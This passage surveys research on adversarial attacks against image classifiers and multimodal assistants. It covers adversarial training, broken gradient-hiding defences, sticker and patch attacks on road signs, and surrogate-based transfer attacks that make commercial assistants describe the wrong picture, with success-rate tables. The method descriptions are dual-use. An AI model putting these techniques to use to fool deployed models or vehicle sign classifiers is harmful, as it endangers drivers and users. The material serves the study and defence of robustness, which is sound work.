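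Six volunteers sorted images overlaid with one of the most damaging masks, at its highest opacity, into ten classes and got 93 per cent right. The 86-million-parameter DINOv2 got 87 per cent right, and ResNet-50, an older network with 26 million parameters, got 26 per cent. After training on images with a similar mask, ResNet-50 also reached 87 per cent, so this training made up for its much smaller size.

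### Why fewer random errors add little distance

A model can become much better at handling random changes to an image and still be easy to attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explained how robustness to random changes and robustness to attacks are connected in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, and someone makes many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is also σ, however many pixels the image has. If a share μ of the noisy copies ends up on the wrong side, the distance from the clean image to the boundary must be:

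d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area under it to the left. For 1 per cent it is −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away. If σ is 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.23. The typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.5 away from the original, more than 20 times as far. This is for the same reason that random changes had so little effect in the linear example of Goodfellow and colleagues.

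| Noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the boundary in standard deviations | Distance if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 |
| 1.6 in a million | 4.65 | 0.47 |

Reducing the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent moves the boundary only a third further away. To double the distance, a model has to make about 6,000 times fewer errors.

The same proportional cut in errors adds more distance between an image and the decision boundary when the error rate is high. On ImageNet-C, the distortions fooled the smallest DINOv2 network 28.3 per cent of the time and the 300-million-parameter version 11.4 per cent. If these were error rates under Gaussian noise, and the same for every image, the distance would roughly double, from 0.57 to 1.21 standard deviations, or from 0.06 to 0.12 with σ at 0.1.

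An attacker can move the image much farther than that. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by 3/255 gives an L2 change of about 4.6. If the boundary is flat and every value has equal weight, the whole change can go straight towards the boundary. To keep the boundary 4.6 away, a model would need an error rate under this noise of less than one in 10⁴⁵⁰, which no experiment could measure. This simplified calculation explains how a model can improve greatly on random distortions while its score under a 3/255 attack stays near zero.

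Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of the noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images were close to the predicted line. For one picture of a panda, the network classified 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when PGD could aim for any wrong label, it found an error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at 0.024. The formula can therefore badly overestimate how safe an image is if the noise seldom reaches the class with the nearest boundary.

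A related result holds for boundaries of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is less than half, then at least half of the copies are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary gives the largest distance possible. A larger model can raise this limit only by reducing its error rate on the noisy copies. The limit applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image they came from, but Ford and colleagues found that the five networks they tested were already close to the limit.

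Most of the distortions that Zimmerli and colleagues used are not Gaussian noise, so the formula applies to them only by analogy. Training can also change the relationship. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images and adversarial training each improved resistance to both noise and attacks, though noise training helped more against noise and adversarial training helped more against attacks. The adversarially trained network's boundary was also further away than the formula predicted.

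### What extra parameters make possible

A theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) seems to favour larger models. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a model needs many parameters to both fit noisy training data and respond smoothly to small changes in its input.

They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, L, the most that the output can change per unit of L2 change in the input. If a model gives scores between −1 and 1 and L is 1, an attacker has to change an image by at least 1 to bring its score from 1 down to 0. If L is 100, a change of 0.01 might be enough. For n training images with d values each and a model with p parameters, the theorem gives, leaving out constants and logarithms:

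L ≥ √(nd/p)

As *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) sets out, the theorem makes three assumptions. The labels must contain some noise that nobody could predict from the inputs. The model's output must change smoothly as its parameters change, and the parameters must not be enormous. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of groups that each do. Isoperimetry means that a smooth function has nearly the same value for almost all inputs:

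probability that |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

Here c is a constant that depends on the inputs. With more dimensions or a smaller L, large departures from the average become rarer.

The proof is easiest to follow if each label is 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss. Any one function with Lipschitz constant L can't output 0 on a large share of inputs and 1 on another large share, because isoperimetry keeps it close to its average. One of the two outputs therefore has probability below about exp(−d/L²). About half of the n images need that output, so the chance that the function fits them all is roughly exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the bound.

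ImageNet has 1.2 million images of 150,528 values each. For this dataset, √(nd/p) is about 93 with 21 million parameters and about 25 with 300 million, and it falls to 1 only at about 180 billion. These figures are illustrative, because the formula omits constants and real photographs probably vary in far fewer directions than they have values. The theorem also does not apply directly to DINOv2, because DINOv2 learned without labels.

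The bound sets only a minimum for L, so a model must be large to fit the data smoothly, but being large does not guarantee that it will. A network with 180 billion parameters could have an L of 1 or 1,000, and ordinary training does not favor the smaller value. If the training set grows as fast as the model, the minimum does not fall. A large L also shows only that the output changes steeply somewhere, not necessarily near a real image.

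The theorem covers only models that fit their training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Nakkiran's network became fragile when it fitted mislabelled images and stayed robust when he stopped training early, which suggests a small model can sometimes avoid the problem by not fitting the noise. Two later papers relax the theorem's assumptions, so its minimum applies in more cases, but meeting that minimum still does not guarantee robustness. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) covers simple networks whose weights can be any size. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) includes models with several outputs, as most classifiers have, and training examples that depend on one another.

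### Earlier comparisons and transfer

Long before DINOv2, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested ordinary networks of different sizes in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They varied the number of filters in every convolutional layer of Inception v3 between half and twice the normal number and left the rest of the design alone. They measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Without adversarial training, networks of intermediate size had the best ratio. They suggested that the largest networks might be overfitting in some way. With adversarial training, robustness generally rose with size.

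They also made an ordinary Inception v3 deeper by adding two blocks of layers. Its accuracy under a weak, one-step attack with a budget of 2/255 rose only slightly, from 30.8 to 33.5 per cent. An iterative attack reduced the normal-sized network's accuracy to 5.5 per cent at 4/255 and 0.7 per cent at 16/255, close to the collapse that Belousov and colleagues found ten years later.

In 2018, Su and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet networks in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* and found that architecture affected robustness more than size did. The more accurate networks also tended to be easier to fool.

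More recent networks also show no simple relationship between size and robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to attack two models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-1.5, with 13 billion parameters, was more accurate than Llama 3.2 Vision on clean images but lost more accuracy under attack. The two models differ in architecture and training, so the result does not isolate the effect of size. It shows that neither billions of parameters nor high accuracy on clean images is enough to prevent a loss of accuracy under attack.

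An attacker who targets a production car usually has to develop the pattern on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the car's model. Neither Belousov et al. nor Zimmerli et al. tested whether larger target models resist transferred patterns better.

In an older study, Kurakin and colleagues computed one-step attacks with a budget of 16/255 on two copies of Inception v3 and kept the ones that fooled the copy they were computed on. Of these, 56 to 58 per cent also fooled the other copy, and 47 to 51 per cent fooled the deeper Inception v4. With an iterative attack, 41 to 46 per cent fooled the other copy and 30 to 33 per cent fooled Inception v4. Inception v4 was somewhat harder to fool, but it also had a different architecture, which can weaken transfer by itself. A carmaker that switches to a larger sign classifier can reasonably expect fewer errors from dirt and bad weather,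 but has much less reason to expect protection from a sticker designed on someone else's model.

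## Training on attacked images and the limits of scaling it

The ordinary networks in the previous comparison failed under gradient attacks at every size tested. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that has remained effective for years against attackers who know the model.

### The attack inside the training loop

Mądry and colleagues look for the weights that give the lowest average loss when every image carries the worst perturbation in the allowed set S. Nobody can find that perturbation exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step:

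x ← Π[ x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) ]

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest value inside it. The attack starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image.

On CIFAR-10, the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 and took seven steps of size 2 from a random start. For example, a value of 128 could end up anywhere from 120 to 136. If it starts at 125 and raising it increases the loss every time, it moves to 127, 129, 131, 133 and 135. The sixth step would take it to 137, so the projection sets it to 136, where it stays. All 3,072 values change together, and the attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so a value can also reverse direction. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, so it can't make these corrections.

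The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. This might not lower the worst-case loss, because the new weights may have a different worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does if the loss function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

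The attack might also stop at a mild perturbation while a far worse one exists elsewhere within the budget. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The runs ended at very different perturbations with nearly the same loss and no outliers. Based on these experiments, they conjectured but did not prove that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD.

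One-step attacks take less computation but don't work for adversarial training. When larger perturbations were allowed, networks trained on fast-gradient images learned to handle the narrow set of images that the method produces, but had no resistance to PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues had measured the benefit of adversarial training on digits with the same one-step attack they trained on, so they probably overstated the protection.

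The table shows how the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a second network trained the same way | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinary copy of the network | 86.0% |

The last two rows matter most for road signs because they cover attacks transferred from a surrogate model. Perturbations made on an ordinary surrogate hardly affected the robust network, but those made on an adversarially trained surrogate, which an attacker can also train, did more damage.

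Network size matters more when training on attacked images than in ordinary training. The boundary between classes can be fairly simple if it only has to separate the training images. If it also has to keep every perturbed version of each image on the correct side, it may need a more complex shape than a small network can represent. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify well when trained without attacks. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks got larger.

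Training on attacked images takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much a common version with ten attack steps needs, using one forward pass (computing the network's output for an image) as the unit. Ordinary training needs about three units per image, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass that computes the gradients. Each attack step needs two, because it computes gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. The ten steps therefore take 20 units, and one more pass records the output for the clean image. The weight update takes six, because the loss they use, TRADES, involves both the clean and the attacked image. It adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for how far the attack shifts the network's output. The total is 27 units, or nine times the computation of ordinary training. The simpler K + 1 estimate, where K is the number of attack steps,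 gives eleven times, because it counts each attack step as a full training step.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Researchers proposed many other defences, and most of those tested carefully failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers that reported robustness to white-box attacks, all from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while keeping their changes to the images within the limits set in the original papers.

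Rounding an image's colours before classifying it is a simple way to hide the gradient. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. But the rounded image is still close to the original, so the attacker can round as usual when computing the network's output and ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is good enough to find an adversarial example. The dithering that Belousov and colleagues proposed also rounds colours, so their test against attackers who knew about it deserves more weight than their other results.

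Some defences alter the image at random so that the attacker never gets the same gradient twice. Athalye and colleagues attacked these defences by averaging the gradient over many random alterations. They had used the same method to make a 3D-printed turtle that was classified as a rifle from many angles.

They also listed signs of a hidden gradient. If a one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one, or a black-box attack more often than a white-box one, the attack that should be stronger has probably got stuck. An attack with no limit on the change should always succeed, because it can replace the whole image, so a defence that survives one is suspect.

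Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training showed none of these signs of hidden gradients and kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Of the seven defences with hidden gradients, four fell to zero accuracy. The ninth defence, a variant of adversarial training that relied partly on one-step attacks, kept 15 per cent accuracy against perturbations limited to about half the size.

### A standard test

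A defence can also look strong because the researchers tuned their attack badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failed attacks to PGD itself. PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make the attack much weaker. The cross-entropy loss can also flatten when a network is very confident, which leaves the attack little gradient to follow.

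Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 10, 6 and 2, which makes the top class about 98 per cent likely. Multiplying all its scores by 100 doesn't change its answers or make it harder to fool, but it raises the network's confidence so close to 100 per cent that a computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then fails, which makes the network look robust.

Croce and Hein replaced the loss with one based on a ratio, the correct class's lead over the runner-up divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the ratio is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 does not change it.

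Croce and Hein's test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD, each using a different loss, that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and Square Attack searches without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than had been published for all but two. In 13 cases it was lower by more than 10 per cent.

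Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public ranking based on this test, with perturbations limited to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They exclude models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation while classifying, because no standard test handles these reliably. They also invite stronger attacks designed for particular models.

In the table that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network, classifies 94.78 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture classifies 92.16 per cent of clean images and 67.73 per cent of attacked ones correctly. No increase in the size of an ordinary model has produced a comparable gain in accuracy on attacked images.

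### What more computation buys

The best CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 rose from 44 to 71 per cent in six years, according to Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 networks to find out whether more computation would keep the figure rising. For the best results at each level of computation, they found:

accuracy ∝ (computation)^0.01

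Ten times the computation would raise an accuracy of 60 per cent to only 61.4 per cent. Reaching 70 per cent would take about five million times the computation. The five-million figure is very rough, because the exponent is rounded and the experiments spanned only a factor of about 100 in computation, but accuracy clearly rises very little as computation increases.

The best of these 320 networks reached 60.14 per cent, while other researchers had passed 70. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce one published result of 63.58 per cent and got 59.92, although they had checked their code against the original. Their curve may therefore be somewhat too low. It also covers a limited set of training recipes, with at most a million synthetic images added to the 50,000 real ones.

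More and better training images seem to explain much of the progress. In the table by Croce and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16, a network with about 266 million parameters, reached 57.14 per cent in 2020 with CIFAR-10 images alone and 65.87 per cent with extra images. In 2023 it reached 70.69 per cent with synthetic images from a better generator. A network about a seventh of its size, trained by the same 2023 method, reached 67.31 per cent. The sevenfold increase in size therefore added 3.4 points, while the changes in data and method added 13.6.

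Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the effects of size and data together. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, their formula for the loss on the test set is:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

L combines the loss on clean and attacked images. These constants apply to ideal synthetic images, whose statistics match those of the real ones. A separate straight-line fit converts the loss into accuracy under attack:

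accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L

The first two terms of L shrink as the network and the training set grow, but the last is constant. With an infinitely large network and unlimited images, L is 0.48 and the accuracy is 0.898, which is the predicted plateau near 90 per cent. Real generators are worse than ideal. Correcting for the image quality of the best generator used raises the constant from 0.48 to about 0.56, which lowers the plateau to about 84 per cent.

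The formula also led to better training. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. Using the same amount of computation as the 70.69 per cent network, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and reached 71.59 per cent. Their best network, with 366 million parameters, reached 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack after training on 500 million images with more than 10²¹ operations.

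They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with ideal images. That is hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips. Their formula implies that the best way to use this computation is to train a network of nearly 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images, for a task with ten classes and 32-by-32-pixel images.

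These figures are rough estimates, because they extend a curve over more than eight further orders of magnitude and assume that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy holds well beyond any accuracy a network has reached. The plateau could easily be several points higher or lower. But both studies found steeply diminishing returns, and a moderate error in the formula would not make 10³⁰ operations feasible.

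### Images that people also get wrong

A plateau at 90 per cent may not be a fault in the method, because people also mislabel some attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. The people were right about 64 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44 per cent of the time. If the people had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46 per cent.

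The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, and some of the images fairly clearly showed the wrong animal. The rest showed nothing that people could recognise reliably.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
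|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

No classifier should be expected to reach 100 per cent, because some of the images are invalid. But removing those images raises the network's score and people's score by about the same amount, so they don't explain why the network does worse.

Three people from the same team are a very small sample. The pictures were also tiny and hard to read, and even on the clean versions the three averaged only about 89 per cent, 25 points higher than on the attacked ones. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered their score further.

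It is still fair to call the problem unsolved, since the gap is about 17 points on a simple task. But the target is closer to 90 per cent than to 100, so a network at 74 per cent has less far to go than it would if the target were a perfect score. The target may also be below 100 per cent for road signs, because a slight change can turn a small, blurred 3 into an 8. Researchers who attack low-resolution signs should check that people can still read them.

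### Recent leaders and larger datasets

The CIFAR-10 record has hardly changed since 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones, and none of the 98 in the main CIFAR-10 category is more recent than 2024. It ranks *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies a robust network after training, first at 75.28 per cent. But the table by Croce and colleagues lists it at 73.10 per cent, second to the network from Bartoldson and colleagues. The higher figure is probably from AutoAttack and the lower one from a stronger attack, since RobustBench is meant to report the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

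Bunzel measured how much accuracy robust models lose on clean images, which papers on defences seldom report. His fairest comparison uses only robust models for which he found the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture. On average, the robust models were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, both at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, the average loss was 8.5 points at 4/255. The 30 robust ImageNet models in his study averaged 73.12 per cent accuracy on clean images and 46.69 per cent on attacked ones.

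The training recipes differ too, so adversarial training may not account for the whole loss. Still, a carmaker would give up some accuracy on ordinary signs for protection against attacks that may be very rare. The best recent CIFAR-10 networks lose much less accuracy than the average, but they needed hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

Larger datasets have also helped on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes adversarial training of a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images. It reports beating the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack at 4/255 by 11.4 points. To reduce the computation needed, the researchers trained mostly on shrunken images with weak attacks, and used full-size images and stronger attacks only at the end. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) extends the approach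 to models that learn from images and their captions, and reports an advantage of about 20 points over earlier robust models of that kind.

These gains are much larger than the CIFAR-10 curves would predict. The 2024 project enlarged both the network and the dataset, so we can't tell from its record which mattered more. But the record suggests that the forecasts for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 real images, may be too pessimistic for tasks with many varied photographs.

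### From small pixel changes to stickers

None of these scores measures resistance to stickers. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient. Athalye and colleagues warn that training against one kind of perturbation gives only limited protection against others.

Adversarial training can make a network less accurate in fog. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with dense simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4 per cent correctly, and the three adversarially trained ones between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent. Adversarial training helps on average across the distortions in the collection of distorted images they used, but anyone who used it for road signs would need to test it in fog.

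*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2020) tested whether defenses against pixel changes also protect against physical attacks. It used three well-known attacks: printed glasses that fool face recognition, stickers on stop signs, and adversarial patches. Standard adversarial training with PGD gave very limited protection against all three.

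They then kept the training method and changed the attack. Their attacker may place one small rectangle anywhere in the image and fill it with any colours. The simplest version chooses the position by sliding a grey rectangle across the image and finding where it raises the loss most. PGD then optimises the pixels inside the rectangle. Networks trained against this attack became highly robust to the three physical attacks, although neither glasses nor graffiti look much like a rectangle. The set S therefore doesn't have to match the real attack exactly, but it must allow large changes in a small area.

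This protection has been shown only against the attacks used to test it, whereas certified defences can prove that no patch up to a certain size will change the label. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) classify an image many times, each time from a narrow strip, and choose the label with the most votes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 possible positions for a vertical strip four pixels wide, if strips may wrap around the edge. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. Each changed vote can take one from the leading class and give one to its rival, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe whatever the patch looks like.

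The guarantee lowers accuracy because a strip contains much less information than the whole image. Levine and Feizi could certify about 57.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images against a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and their classifier was right on about 83.8 per cent of clean images. An earlier method certified 30.3 per cent and was right on 47.8 per cent of clean images. PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image, loses much less accuracy. On ImageNet it is right on 83.9 per cent of clean images and certifies 62.1 per cent against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image.

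Road signs are difficult for both methods. A narrow strip of a speed-limit sign may leave out the digit that distinguishes it from other limits, and PatchCleanser may cover that digit. A guarantee against one patch also doesn't apply to several stickers spread over a sign, as in the 2017 experiment.

An attacker can also start from an image that isn't a real road sign. In *DARTS* (2018), Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues altered images such as logos and blank signs until a classifier labelled them as a particular road sign. Against adversarially trained classifiers, these attacks could do better than attacks that started from real signs. That makes sense, because adversarial training covers only images close to the training images, and a logo is far from all of them. The same paper describes signs made with lenticular printing, which show different pictures from different angles, so a driver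 and a camera mounted elsewhere on the car may see different signs.

Adding more perturbed stop signs to the training set would do little to keep the classifier from labeling an altered logo as a road sign. The classifier would also need training images of things that aren't road signs, and a "no sign" output.

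## Multimodal models, from commercial assistants to driving systems

Most of the image networks compared so far had fewer than 3 billion parameters and did one narrow task. Commercial multimodal assistants such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are probably much larger, and they can discuss almost any picture. If size and general ability made a model hard to fool, these assistants should be among the hardest.

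### Describing the wrong picture

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked 11 commercial models and six open ones. (A different Jia led the 2022 attack on a production car.) They altered each of 1,000 photographs so that a model would describe another, randomly chosen photograph instead. No colour value changed by more than 16/255, about 6 per cent of the range and twice the usual limit. They computed the changes on open surrogate models.

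To judge the result, they asked the attacked model to briefly describe the altered photograph and the target photograph. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The weakest older attack in the comparison succeeded no more than 0.2 per cent of the time on any commercial model, so GPT-4o seldom finds a match by accident. But the measure misses some errors, because an attack counts as a failure if the model describes neither photograph correctly.

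The researchers tested the five newest models in August 2026, and the new attack succeeded on 66.7 per cent of pairs on average across the five. The table also covers some of these models' predecessors and two slightly older attacks.

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
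| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The three GPT-5.6 models resisted all three attacks better than GPT-5.5 did, and Claude Opus 5 did somewhat better than Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than its predecessor. With 1,000 pairs, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points between two models, so the change in Gemini may not be real, but the improvement in GPT is too large to be explained by chance alone. Even so, the new attack fooled the most resistant model in the table more than half the time.

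### Why open encoders work as surrogates

The two main parts of a multimodal model are usually an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses these numbers and the user's question to write an answer. Companies keep the encoders of their commercial models secret, but many capable encoders are freely available. One of the best-known families is CLIP, whose networks learn from web images and their captions to give a picture and its caption similar numbers.

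Encoders trained on similar tasks and pictures probably come to rely on similar features. So if several open encoders represent an altered photograph of a dog almost as they would a photograph of a ship, a closed encoder may well do the same. The attacker needs only a picture of what they want the model to describe, without any text or list of classes.

The error then occurs in the image encoder, before the language model runs. The language model receives numbers that indicate a ship and writes a fluent description of a ship. A larger language model should therefore help little if the encoder stays much the same.

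Results for the open model Qwen2.5-VL fit this explanation. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded on 82.1 per cent of pairs with the 7-billion-parameter version and 82.3 per cent with the 72-billion-parameter version. Nearly all of the extra parameters are in the language model. Using a different attack, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of 86.0 and 85.9 per cent, respectively. This group is not the one that tested four production cars, but it shares a researcher with Jia and colleagues. Earlier comparisons showed that larger image encoders cope better with blur and masks, but here a tenfold increase in total size made almost no difference to the success of transferred attacks.

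### Newer models against older attacks

Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks on successive versions of three commercial model families, using the same image pairs and judge. They again limited perturbations to 16/255 and required a similarity of 0.5 for success.

| Model | M-Attack (2025) | Wang and colleagues' attack (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 60.8% |
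| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 76.5% |

M-Attack's success rate against GPT fell by two-thirds between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But the newer attack fooled GPT-5.4 almost as often as M-Attack had fooled GPT-4o, so better attacks cancelled most of the improvement. Gemini's robustness improved less than GPT's, and Claude's got worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that updating a model does not guarantee better robustness, and that the differences between versions may have several causes.

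Transfer also depends on how closely the target resembles the surrogates. If a company switches to an encoder unlike the open ones, transferred attacks will fail more often, even if an attacker with full access could still fool the new encoder easily. The drop for GPT is good news for users, who mostly face attackers without access, but it is weaker evidence that the model perceives images more as people do.

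*On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) often found lower attack success rates on GPT-5 models than on GPT-4.1 models, but its test makes this hard to interpret. The researchers altered a photograph by at most 2/255 and changed one word of its caption. They then asked each model whether the picture and caption matched, and counted "mismatch" as a success. The success rate was about 72 per cent for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, 34.6 per cent for GPT-5 Nano and 49.5 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. On a smaller set of pairs, it was 56.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 45.2 per cent for GPT-5.5.

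If the new word changes what the caption describes, "mismatch" may be the right answer. A model could then lower the attack's score by accepting more captions as matches, without recognizing the image any better. The results could therefore reflect improved resistance to perturbed images, a change in how the models evaluate text, or both.

### Why published rates do not form a trend

M-Attack fooled GPT-4o on 68.1 per cent of pairs, and Jia and colleagues' attack fooled the five newest models on 66.7 per cent. The two figures are similar because the attack improved along with the models. M-Attack itself succeeds far less often on recent GPT models than on GPT-4o.

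Other differences between studies can matter as much. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) also ran M-Attack on two of the models that Jia and colleagues tested.

| M-Attack's success rate | Jia and colleagues | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 9% |

Claude is easier to fool than Gemini in one study and far harder in the other. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used different surrogates, 100 image pairs instead of 1,000, and a success threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5. The lower threshold may have raised Gemini's figure, but it can't explain Claude's low one, because lowering the threshold can only turn failures into successes. The difference in surrogates is a more likely cause.

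The choice of images can affect an attack's measured success rate, even within one paper. In the main test by Jia and colleagues, the new attack succeeded on 75.0 per cent of the 1,000 pairs, averaged over six commercial models. In further experiments on the same models with 100 pairs, the average was 85.5 per cent. The two older attacks also scored about 10 points higher on the smaller set, so those pairs were probably easier.

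The automatic judge seems fairly reliable. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had people check 300 results, and the human verdicts matched the automatic ones in 93.7 per cent of cases. However, the success rate can still vary widely depending on the threshold used.

A comparison of models therefore has to use the same attack, images and judge for each model. Even then, it measures resistance to only one attack, which may soon be out of date. To estimate how easy a model is to fool today, researchers also need to test it with the strongest attack they can find. The two kinds of test can give opposite impressions of progress.

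### Thinking for longer

Some models reason through a problem in steps before answering, and a user or developer can let them use more computation to do so. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested whether this makes models harder to attack. The main experiments used o1-preview and o1-mini, mostly on text. The success rate of many attacks, though not all, fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any adversarial training.

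The study also included a test on photographs that other researchers had perturbed to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Longer reasoning helped with these too. But the perturbations were made in advance against older models, so the test could not show how a reasoning model would do against an attacker who prepared new images for it.

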